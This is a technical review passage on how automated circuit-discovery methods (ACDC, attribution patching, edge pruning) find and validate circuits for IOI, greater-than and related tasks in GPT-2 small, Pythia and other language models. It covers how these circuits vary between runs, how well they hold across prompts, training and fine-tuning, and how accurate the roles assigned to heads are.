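ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, the effect of a component with output a on a score m is

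```
exact effect            = m(clean run, with a set to its corrupted value) − m(clean run)

attribution patching    ≈ (slope of m at clean a) · (corrupted a − clean a)

integrated gradients    ≈ (average slope of m between clean a and corrupted a)
                          · (corrupted a − clean a)
```

The slope, or gradient, is the rate at which m changes for a very small change in a. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all components, so the whole estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from the clean value of a to the corrupted one. If m is flat near the clean value and falls steeply further on, attribution patching will show almost no effect.

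Integrated gradients reduce this error by measuring the slope at several points along the way; Marks and colleagues used ten. The amount of computation grows with the number of points. It also grows with the number of layers, because components that feed one another need separate calculations.

Marks and colleagues found that plain attribution patching was accurate for most parts of the models they studied, but underestimated the effects of the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there. The underestimate could matter for IOI, where knocking out the first MLP layer alone makes GPT-2 small rank the wrong name above the right one.

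Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with an older gradient method that is nearly the same as attribution patching. The older method ranks whole components, ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and rescales the scores within each layer. The table shows how well each method separated the connections in the hand-found circuits from all the others, across a range of circuit sizes. A perfect score is 1, and random choices would score 0.5.

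| Replacement | Score used in the search | ACDC, IOI | Gradients, IOI | ACDC, greater-than | Gradients, greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another prompt | match to full output | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Another prompt | task score | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Zero | match to full output | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Zero | task score | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

ACDC does better with the first row's settings, but the gradient method depends much less on the settings. The greater-than circuit in which all 68 connections were correct came from the second row's settings, where ACDC scored below 0.5 overall. That circuit therefore shows what ACDC can do at a well-chosen threshold, but a researcher without a hand-found circuit for comparison would have to guess the threshold.

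Edge attribution patching applies the gradient estimate to individual connections. Conmy and colleagues mention a follow-up study in which the method worked very well, but it was no better at finding both heads in the either-or example.

### The hand-found circuit as answer key

These scores treat the hand-found circuit as correct. If the people who found it missed a head, a search scores better by missing that head too than by finding it. High agreement can therefore mean that both methods missed the same heads.

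The answer keys are incomplete. In Conmy and colleagues' tests, the IOI key had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, and the greater-than key scored 72 percent to the full model's 84 percent. The keys also depend on how Conmy and colleagues turned published descriptions into lists of connections. For IOI, they joined every head in one class to every head in the next, which helped bring the key to 1,041 connections. For greater-than, they left out many connections into the heads' queries because these would have made up more than half of the circuit.

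A search can correct the hand-found circuit it is judged against, as ACDC did on the docstring task. ACDC left out two heads, 0.2 and 0.4, that the hand-found circuit included, and these turned out to be irrelevant on the prompts used. It also found head 1.0, which the original researchers had added later to improve performance, and showed for the first time where that head fits in the circuit. When ACDC scored circuits by logit difference, it found one with 98 connections that reached 0.32, compared with 0.48 for the full model. The 37 hand-found connections reached only −1.6, so on average they favoured the wrong argument name.

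One way to avoid the circularity is to test searches on models with a built-in circuit. ACDC perfectly recovered the circuits in two transformers compiled from short programs when it replaced activations with zeros (zero ablation), but did badly when it replaced them with values from other inputs. Miller and colleagues later showed that, for one of these models, the circuit used as the correct answer was correct only under zero ablation. InterpBench (2024), a collection of partly artificial transformers, also provides known circuits. Such models can be used to test whether a search finds a circuit known to exist, but they are less informative about trained models, in which a task may not have a single neat circuit.

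Researchers can also score a circuit without an answer key, by how well it reproduces the model for its size. MIB (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives higher scores to circuits that perform well with few components. Conmy and colleagues made a similar comparison for induction in a two-layer model with 305 connections. For circuits of more than 20 connections, ACDC matched the model's output slightly better than the other methods at the same size. Components that people missed don't affect such comparisons, but the comparisons still have the problems of faithfulness scores.

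Conmy and colleagues also ran the searches on models that no longer performed the task because their weights had been scrambled. A method that still finds a "circuit" in such a model is probably fitting noise. All the methods did better on the real models, but the gradient method could partly restore a scrambled model's behaviour when it used zero ablation. A third method, which learns by trial which components to keep, could also do this.

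### IOI and greater-than with learned features

A whole head or MLP layer may do several things, so newer methods divide activations into learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set, and these features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, Marks and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of the performance on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The feature circuits also included error terms, which hold what the features missed, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged performance.

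Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used learned features to revisit IOI in GPT-2 small. They replaced the MLP layers with transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input through sparse features. Once the attention weights are fixed, each feature is a weighted sum of earlier ones, with negative results set to zero. The researchers can trace a logit back through these sums without ablating anything, so backup heads have no ablation to compensate for. They then explain the important attention weights separately, as matches between features in the queries and features in the keys.

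Ge and colleagues report that the IOI circuits they found agree closely with the hand-found circuit, but differ subtly between sentences that begin "When Mary and John" and those that begin "When John and Mary". Averaging over both orders would hide this difference, which fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion that GPT-2 small uses slightly different circuits for different templates.

The same method gave a more detailed picture of an induction head in GPT-2 small. In a sentence with two mentions of "WebM", head 5.1 attends from the second "Web" to the first "M". A feature for "Web" in the query matches a feature in the key that represents "the previous token was Web". The feature in the key comes mainly through head 2.2, one of the two previous-token heads in the IOI circuit. For this head and this sentence, at least, the keys come from a previous-token head, which the usual test on random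 tokens can't show.

The results agree less well for greater-than. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. Each feature in such a transcoder reads the input of one MLP layer and helps predict the output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder had 589,824 features and a token accuracy of 59 percent, so it is only a rough substitute for the model's MLP layers. The analysis added a correction for the transcoder's errors.

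Goodfire traced the features that contributed to the ten most likely completions of "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Information moved from the "11" to the last position, where most of the activity was in late layers, broadly matching the circuit found by hand. Goodfire then measured how some of the features that were easiest to interpret affected each possible end year, using about 100 start years.

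One of these features was active only for start years from 06 to 14 and promoted years from about 10 to 30. This fits Hanna and colleagues' account, in which different neurons are active for different start years. But the feature with the most influence on "18" promoted years after 12 whatever the start year was, so it promoted large numbers in general without comparing them with the start year. For a war that began in 1790, it would still promote 1762.

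The difference may come partly from the methods. Hanna and colleagues looked for components whose effect changed when the last two digits of the start year became 01. Their method would miss a component that is equally active for 1701 and 1711, even if it contributed a lot to the answer. Goodfire's method includes such components, but it selected all its features from a single prompt, so the features may have more to do with wars that began in 1711 than with greater-than in general.

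### Two circuits with little in common

Even if two methods agree on a circuit, the model may contain others that would pass the same tests, as in the either-or example. Méloux and colleagues (2025) used simple models and tasks to study whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question in language models.

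Chen and colleagues used a search that gives every connection an adjustable score and learns which connections to keep. It favours small, accurate circuits whose removal makes the model fail. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections. They set everything outside the circuit to zero and counted an IOI prompt as correct if the right name was more probable than the wrong one.

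| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of those in either circuit. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Overlaps were similarly low for the docstring task and several grammar tasks, at 5 to 11 percent between circuits that were at least 91 percent accurate.

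The two IOI circuits overlap more when we count components instead of connections, sharing 64.2 percent of the components that appear in either one. But each circuit includes about 70 percent of the model's components, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54 percent. Their size also makes them very different from the hand-found circuit, which includes 18 percent of the heads.

Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times with the penalty. The circuits had 929 connections on average, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. They take this as evidence against a common core, but 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no connections, and the 11 shared ones alone produced the right name on more than 90 percent of prompts.

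### How much results vary between runs

Searches can also find different circuits when nobody is trying to make them differ. Most of the figures in the table come from Chen and colleagues, and the last is from Punzo and colleagues. Overlap is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in any of them.

| Search | Task | What changed between runs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
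| Chen and colleagues' search, without the penalty | IOI | random starting point | 18.5% for one pair |
| ACDC, values from other prompts | IOI | order of heads within a layer | 29% across all runs |
| ACDC, zeros | IOI | order of heads within a layer | 4% across all runs |
| Edge Pruning, matching the full output | IOI | random starting point | at least 34% for any pair |
| Edge Pruning, matching the right answer | IOI | random starting point | at least 6.4% for any pair |
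| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | animacy | sample of prompts | 80–100% |

Edge Pruning also learns which connections to keep, but it replaces the rest with values from other prompts. The figures "across all runs" count only connections that every run found, so they are lower than the overlap between two typical runs would be.

ACDC found different circuits when it tested the heads in a layer in a different order, although the order should not matter because those heads work in parallel. One would expect this if some heads can substitute for others. When the replacement values came from other prompts, about half of the connections in an average circuit appeared in every run.

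Chen and colleagues also tested edge attribution patching by changing only the names in the IOI prompts. The circuits overlapped less as they included more connections, and they performed much worse than ACDC circuits of the same size.

Punzo and colleagues got far more stable results with the integrated-gradients version. In each of four models, they ran the search on three samples of prompts, and all three runs reached the same faithfulness at the same circuit size. Their circuits were 86 to 94 percentage points more faithful than random ones. Each sample contained 500 pairs of prompts with the same sentence pattern, and the score was averaged over hundreds of nouns, so any one word probably had little effect.

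High overlap shows that a search is repeatable, which helps other researchers check a result, but not that the circuit is unique. A method that always keeps the highest-ranked connections will return nearly the same circuit each time, even if the model contains another that works as well.

### Redundant mechanisms or weak tests

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are active in the model during normal operation. Alternatively, circuits that the model doesn't use may pass the tests.

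They support their conclusion with a mathematical argument. If each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits, and there are many more sets of connections than distinguishable results, some very different sets must have nearly the same effect. This is plausible, but the proof shows only that two circuits behave like each other, and it assumes that they also behave like the full model. The argument also gets weaker with each added prompt, because the two sets must have matching effects on every prompt. The proof treats each head and MLP layer as a single unit, so GPT-2 small has 156 units and at most 2^156 sets of them. With 200 prompts, the proof must allow for at least 2^200 possible results, which is more than the number of sets.

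Independent evidence, such as the three name movers in the IOI circuit, shows some redundancy. But circuits A and B don't behave like two mechanisms that each work on their own in the intact model. If they did, removing A should leave B able to do the task. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, but the model then gets only 46.2 percent of prompts right. Either the 96 connections that A and B share are essential, or B works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

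The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found suggests how a circuit could pass a test without reflecting how the model normally works. It has three connections, which lead from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. On its own, it chooses the right name on 86.7 percent of IOI prompts. But head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so it normally lowers the score of "Mary", the right name. In the three-connection circuit, its queries and keys receive no input, so it presumably attends equally to every token and lowers each name's score in proportion to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the score of "John" falls further and the circuit chooses "Mary". This would be something the head can really do, but not how the full model usually finds the answer.

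Chen and colleagues tested whether a circuit needs these three connections. When they excluded all three from the search, it found no circuit more than 80 percent accurate on IOI as a whole. It did find accurate circuits when the names came in the same order in every prompt, and they infer from this that the core is not essential. But when the order is fixed, a circuit can succeed by always copying the name in one position. Wang and colleagues ruled out this shortcut by swapping the names.

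They also removed the connections from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. The second result is hard to explain, especially for the two connections into and out of head 10.7, because cutting either one already breaks the path through that head.

The results for ACDC and Edge Pruning also suggest that weak tests explain much of the variety. Circuits overlapped more when ACDC used values from other prompts instead of zeros, and when Edge Pruning had to match the model's full output instead of just the right answer. Still, some pairs of Edge Pruning circuits overlapped by only 34 percent under the stricter requirement, even though the circuits chose the right name on 97 percent of prompts on average.

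## Whether a circuit holds for other prompts and models

Even if several methods agree on a circuit, it may apply only to the prompts tested. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit with 15 templates, all of which repeat one name and mention the other once. On other sentences, GPT-2 small might use the same heads for the same jobs, send different information to those heads, or use other heads. The same is possible in a model of another size, or in GPT-2 small after further training.

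### Repeating the indirect object

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts that mention the indirect object more than once:

```
DoubleIO:  John and Mary … Mary … John gave a drink to
TripleIO:  John and Mary … Mary … Mary … John gave a drink to
```

The extra mentions are in short sentences such as "Mary was happy", and the right answer is still "Mary". The three-step algorithm should fail on these prompts because it removes both names. A milder version that removed only the most frequent name would output "John" on the TripleIO prompts. Wang and colleagues had tried similar prompts on the full model, but not on the circuit alone.

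The table shows the average logit difference over 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model's preference for "Mary" weakens with each extra mention of the name, as expected if the model avoids repeated names. The circuit's preference stays strong, so the circuit is no longer a faithful account of the model.

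The circuit does better because of how the test works. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", the position where they matter on ordinary prompts. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, including these heads' output at the second "Mary". In the intact model, that output signals that Mary is repeated too. Without it, the S-inhibition heads receive only the signal that John is repeated, so they steer the name movers away from John.

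Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after their label for the second mention of the subject. The test in effect reveals the answer, because researchers have to mark the position of the second "John" before they can run the circuit, and the circuit can then detect repetition only there.

Attention patterns support this explanation. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but more than twice as much to the second "John" in the circuit. Heads 3.0, 5.5 and 5.9, which detect repetition, shift in the same direction. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". It is unclear why these two heads do so, but they might simply attend to the most recent name, which is the second "John" in all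 these prompts.

The researchers then looked for circuits that matched the model on the new prompts. They restored the paths from the second "Mary" to the three duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads, which added 10 connections to the original 110. On DoubleIO prompts, the circuit's logit difference fell to 1.62, or 77 percent of the model's. Another 10 connections, from the third "Mary", brought the difference on TripleIO prompts to 0.97, or 79 percent of the model's. When they repeated the path patching on the new prompts, they found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads and no important new ones.

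This is good evidence that GPT-2 small uses the same heads for the same functions on these prompts. It does not show that the circuit holds as Wang and colleagues specified it, with each head tied to particular positions, because the reported 100 percent overlap in components counts a head once even if it acts at more positions than before.

The larger circuits also don't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model does better when "Mary" comes first in the sentence, and Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous token head 2.2 determines the choice, because it attends mainly to whichever name comes first. But if the circuit works as described, marking Mary's first mention should help the model suppress Mary, which would make it do worse on those prompts, so something else must cause the effect of word order.

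### One circuit per prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method, ACC++, works backwards from the heads that directly favour the right answer:

1. Take a head and the position it attends to.
2. Split the attention score into contributions from earlier components, and split each contribution into separate directions using a standard decomposition of the head's W_QK matrix.
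3. Subtract the most influential pieces until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The subtracted pieces are the "signals" that caused the attention.
4. Repeat the procedure for the heads that sent those signals.

This takes a single run of the model, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a corrupted prompt.

Franco and colleagues applied the method to IOI prompts in 15 wordings and both name orders, using only prompts the model got right. The right name comes before the repeated one in the answer-first order ("When Mary and John …, John gave") and after it in the answer-second order ("When John and Mary …, John gave"). GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order, with no obvious subdivision by wording. The circuits in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed many smaller groups based on wording.

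The two groups in GPT-2 small share many signals and differ mainly in what reaches name mover 9.9. In the typical answer-second circuit, four heads add a signal to the correct name that means roughly "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 adds a matching signal at the last position, and the name mover attends to the name where the two signals match. In the answer-first circuit, the correct name is not the second item, and the name mover relies on vaguer signals about sentence structure.

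The signal on the correct name enters the name mover through its keys, and the keys also contributed to some of the mistakes Zhang and colleagues studied.

The descriptions of the signals are tentative. A language model wrote them, and only 63 percent of the GPT-2 small signals had a description that fitted the signal's strongest examples reliably better than it fitted random text. The grouping also weights every signal equally, so many small differences could put two circuits that work similarly into different groups.

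These results are compatible with those of Nainani and colleagues, who compared heads and the connections between them. Franco and colleagues also compared what passes along those connections. The same name mover can copy the answer in both orders but use different cues to find it in each.

Similarly, in a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.88 for two measures of relatedness, but these correlations are based on only six pairs of languages.

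### Moving a circuit to another version of the task

If two circuits differ but each works on the other's prompts, the difference may not matter much. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using attribution patching with integrated gradients. They made 32 versions of four tasks, including seven of IOI, and searched for a circuit on each. The circuits contained 5 percent of the model's connections.

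They then scored each circuit by normalised faithfulness on other versions of the same task. A circuit failed to transfer if it did worse than the circuit found on that version, by more than resampling the test prompts could explain. The IOI results were:

| Model | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
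| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Across all four tasks, 43 of 136 pairs transferred both ways, 86 one way and 7 neither way. Replacing the names with letters ("Person X and Person Y") caused failures in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on letters. On names, the letter circuit scored 0.60 and the name circuit 0.73. The letter prompts also repeat the word "Person" before every letter, and the model's induction heads may match that repetition too.

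The next table gives more of the scores for GPT-2 small. "Mixed orders" combines answer-first and answer-second prompts. "Extra sentence" prompts mention the right name again, much like the DoubleIO prompts.

| Circuit found on | Answer first | Answer second | Mixed orders | Extra sentence | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Answer second | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
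| Mixed orders | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Extra sentence | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The answer-second circuit scores 0.55 on answer-first prompts, almost as well as the circuit found on them (0.59). The answer-first circuit scores only 0.52 on answer-second prompts, where the answer-second circuit scores 0.85. When the researchers measured each connection's effect by direct ablation, the answer-second circuit scored 0.93 on answer-first prompts and 0.94 on its own. One set of connections can therefore work for both orders, even if the signals it carries differ.

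The mixed-orders circuit transfers to the extra-sentence prompts, scoring 0.61 with no sign of S2 hacking. This fits the finding that the model uses the same heads on DoubleIO prompts. This search does not separate token positions, so a circuit can't include a head at the second "John" and exclude it at the second "Mary".

Some of the transfer failures may come from the search. The answer-second circuit scores 0.89 on the extra-sentence prompts, while the circuit found on those prompts scores only 0.56, so the search missed a better circuit of the same size. The allowance for chance also covers only the choice of test prompts, not variation in the search, even though circuits found on separate halves of one version's prompts overlapped by only 58 percent.

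Rai and colleagues treat only the seven cases where circuits failed in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms. The shortfalls in these cases range from 6 to 54 percentage points, and the small ones might disappear if the search were repeated. The results support the narrower claim that a circuit found on one version of a task often does worse on a second version than a circuit found on that second version.

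### How an average can describe no prompt well

Most automatic searches score each connection on every prompt, average the scores and keep the highest. This can go wrong when the prompts use different mechanisms. Suppose half of the prompts need connections a and b, and the other half need c and d:

| Connection | Score on the first half | Score on the second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
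| b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| c | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| d | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A model may use one mechanism on some prompts and a different one on others. If each mechanism needs two connections, a circuit limited to two can end up with one from each and work on no prompt. A circuit with all four connections works on every prompt, but half of them are irrelevant to any particular prompt. A connection that helps on some prompts and hurts on others can also be left out of the circuit because its effects average out to zero.

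The mixed-orders circuit in GPT-2 small resembles the circuit with too little room. It scores 0.40 on answer-first prompts and 0.76 on answer-second prompts, while the circuits found on each order alone score 0.59 and 0.85. Its score of 0.73 on the mixed prompts obscures its poor performance on answer-first prompts. With direct ablation, mixing again lowered the answer-first score, from 0.87 to 0.57, but not the answer-second score. Mixing did not lower the answer-first score in either of the larger models, so the problem does not always occur.

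Rai and colleagues also produced the opposite case, in which one circuit contains two mechanisms. They mixed IOI prompts with a task in which GPT-2 small continues a repeated list of names:

| Circuit found on | Score on IOI | Score on name lists |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Name lists | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Of the connections in the mixture's circuit, 39 percent were also in the IOI circuit but not the name-list circuit, 32 percent were in the name-list circuit but not the IOI circuit, and 27 percent were in both. Someone who saw only the last row could easily conclude that the model has a single mechanism for both tasks. The mixture was deliberate here, but a researcher who unknowingly combined two mechanisms within one task would get an equally reassuring score.

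### Grouping the prompts before the search

To avoid this, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts first. For each prompt, they score every connection and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99 percent of the total score. They then compress each prompt's set to 20 numbers, group prompts with similar numbers, and run the usual search on each group. The groups come from the model's activity, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which prompts belong together.

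In GPT-2 small, the method sorted a mixture of IOI and name-list prompts into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. Within a single task, it did best on the seven pairs of versions where neither version's circuit had transferred to the other, and it put the two versions into largely separate groups each time. For four of these pairs, different groups' circuits also clearly worked on different versions, compared with two of the seven when the groups were random.

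For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The automatic rule for choosing the number of groups also made too many within a task, so the researchers set the number of groups to the number of versions they had put in. A researcher with a new task would not know that number. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses, still to be tested, about where mechanisms differ.

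### Across training and model size

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits for IOI, greater-than and two grammatical tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, across 300 billion tokens of training. Pythia's developers had saved 154 copies of each model during training.

Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, one head stopped promoting the next item in a sequence, a function useful for the greater-than task, while another head began to do so. The models' performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same throughout.

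To find out whether the IOI algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the circuit in the finished Pythia-160M. They then measured how much each of its three steps mattered at earlier points in training and in larger models:

```
importance of a step = effect of ablating the heads that perform it
                       / effect of ablating everything that could supply that step
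```

The circuit's first step detects the repeated name, the second steers the name-mover heads, and in the third those heads write the answer. Once the circuit had formed, each step's importance stayed fairly stable, at above 70 percent for the name movers and generally above 50 percent for the other steps. The same steps were important in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

The circuits differ in some details. Pythia-160M's circuit lacks the duplicate token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, their Pythia counterparts help with the task, because they suppress the repeated name.

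This supports a claim about the algorithm's steps, and is a reason not to expect particular heads to last. Merullo and colleagues likewise found that the kinds of head recurred more reliably than the heads themselves in larger versions of GPT-2. But the researchers chose heads again at each point by testing for the known roles, so they could have missed a new mechanism that developed alongside the old one. A score of 50 percent is easily compatible with such a mechanism. They also averaged over 70 IOI prompts, which would hide the differences between wordings that Franco and colleagues saw in Pythia-160M.

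All the Pythia models have a similar design and learned from the same data, which may make them more alike than models from different developers. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on narrower data. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences and repeated Wang and colleagues' search at several stages. The table gives the average logit differences. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The last column is derived from the reported contribution of the added heads, assuming that they help.

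| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Original circuit's heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 26.2 |

After the training, the original heads still produce most of the result, and the heads that joined the circuit have the same kinds of function. For example, backup head 10.10 became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers also grew stronger, although they lower the right answer's score. GPT-2 small already gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on nearly all IOI prompts, so the training mostly widened that gap.

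This is an easy test for the circuit, because the training rewarded the behaviour the circuit produces. The entity-tracking heads that Prakash and colleagues found also remained after fine-tuning on arithmetic, which is somewhat better evidence that a circuit can persist through unrelated training.

Training on wrong answers had a different effect. When Chhabra and colleagues trained the model on sentences that all ended with the repeated name ("Mark gave flowers to Mark"), the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs. The changes were mostly in heads already in the circuit. Name mover 9.9 now promoted the repeated name, and negative name mover 11.10 suppressed it. A researcher using the old circuit would still find the right heads in this model but would be wrong about what they do.

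When the researchers retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences, the heads returned to their original functions. They observed the same pattern on the greater-than task. But the corrupting training was brief and may have left most of the model's weights close to their old values. The recovery is therefore weak evidence about whether a model trained from scratch would develop the same circuit.

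## Whether the roles given to components are right

A researcher can find the right heads but assign them the wrong roles. This would happen if someone applied the published description of the IOI circuit to the model that Chhabra and colleagues trained on wrong answers. Most faithfulness tests can't detect this mistake because they only keep some heads and replace the rest, so the score doesn't depend on what the researcher believes the heads do.

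### What a label claims

A label such as "duplicate token head" combines claims about where the head reads, what makes it read there and what it writes. Each claim needs its own evidence. Wang and colleagues tested some of them and named others that they had no time to check:

| Claim about a duplicate token head | Evidence | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token | attention on IOI prompts and on repeated random tokens | on random tokens, attention does not follow the repetition |
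| It does so because the two tokens match | unchecked: W_QK should give a high score to a token paired with itself | other pairs score just as high |
| It writes the position of the earlier occurrence | patching in outputs from sentences with a different position changes the answer (tested together with the induction heads); unchecked: W_OV should copy position information | the answer changes with the repeated name but not with its position |

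A researcher can't tell from IOI prompts alone what a head responds to, because several descriptions fit the same word. In the store sentence, "Mary" is the indirect object, the name that occurs only once, the person who isn't giving anything, and the word the model is about to predict. A head that always attends to "Mary" could be responding to any of these. To tell them apart, the researcher needs prompts in which the descriptions fit different words.

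### Labels that fit only some of the time

Haklay and colleagues found a doubtful label while testing whether a language-model agent could explain circuits. Tigges and colleagues had classed head 2.6 in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit as a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. So Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. The previous token got the most attention in only 42 percent of cases.

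This counts against the label as a general description of the head, but not necessarily against the head's place in the circuit. For IOI, the head has to attend to the previous token at one position, the word after the first "John", and ordinary text doesn't test that. Counting only the top token is also crude, because a head that always put 40 percent of its attention on the previous token and 45 percent on another token would score zero. Haklay and colleagues give no figure for an undisputed previous token head, so it is hard to judge how low 42 percent is.

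They found a similar problem in the entity-tracking circuit, where the last group of heads supposedly attends to the right object and copies it to the output. They tested the 40 heads in this group on 500 prompts. Only 12 of them attended most strongly to the right object in more than half of the prompts. Four of the heads show how much the group varies:

| Head | Right object got the most attention | Output favoured a wrong object from the prompt | Replacing the output made the right object more likely |
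|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

The label fits the first two heads well. Head 24.5 seems to copy objects, but usually the wrong one. Llama-7B gets about a third of such prompts wrong, so we would expect some wrong objects, but not this many. Head 14.13 hardly ever attends mainly to the right object, so it must affect the answer in some other way. Prakash and colleagues found the groups by path patching, which selects heads by their effect on later parts of the model, and heads with similar effects can work in different ways.

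### From negative name movers to copy suppression

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 got the label "negative name mover" because they attend to "Mary" on IOI prompts and lower her score. The label leaves open why they attend to her. McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it responds to the model's own predictions, whether or not they are names. With the text "All's fair in love and", this works as follows:

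1. Earlier components predict a word that has already occurred, in this case "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

On an IOI prompt, the earlier components predict "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score. The old label described this behavior correctly, but the behavior is only one instance of a more general rule.

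McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 percent of predictions where the head helped the model most, and 80 percent of the sample fitted the three steps. They then tested the steps separately using the head's weights.

To test what the head writes, they calculated its output when it attends to a single token. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. To test where the head attends, they built a query from the vector that represents a prediction of a token and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The best match was the predicted token 95.7 percent of the time. A head that only attended to repeated tokens might also pass this test, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute their logits. But when the query represented the token itself instead of a prediction of it, the match was much weaker.

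The last test removed everything that the description doesn't cover. A head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each position it attends to. McDougall and colleagues kept a vector only if its token was among the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and then only the part that lowers that token's score. They compared the result with averaging out the head's direct effect altogether:

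```
share explained = 1 − (change in predictions when only copy suppression remains)
                      / (change in predictions when none of the direct effect remains)
```

Copy suppression explained 76.9 percent of the head's effect. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1 percent of the effect, and restricting only which tokens it reads from preserved 95.2 percent.

The second restriction is mild because it keeps the head's real attention weights and only discards some of the sources. McDougall and colleagues recovered less of the head's behaviour when they rebuilt its queries from predicted tokens alone. The description therefore explains which words the head suppresses better than when and how strongly it does so, a gap they acknowledge. The 76.9 percent also covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, although most of the head's benefit to the model comes from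 that effect.

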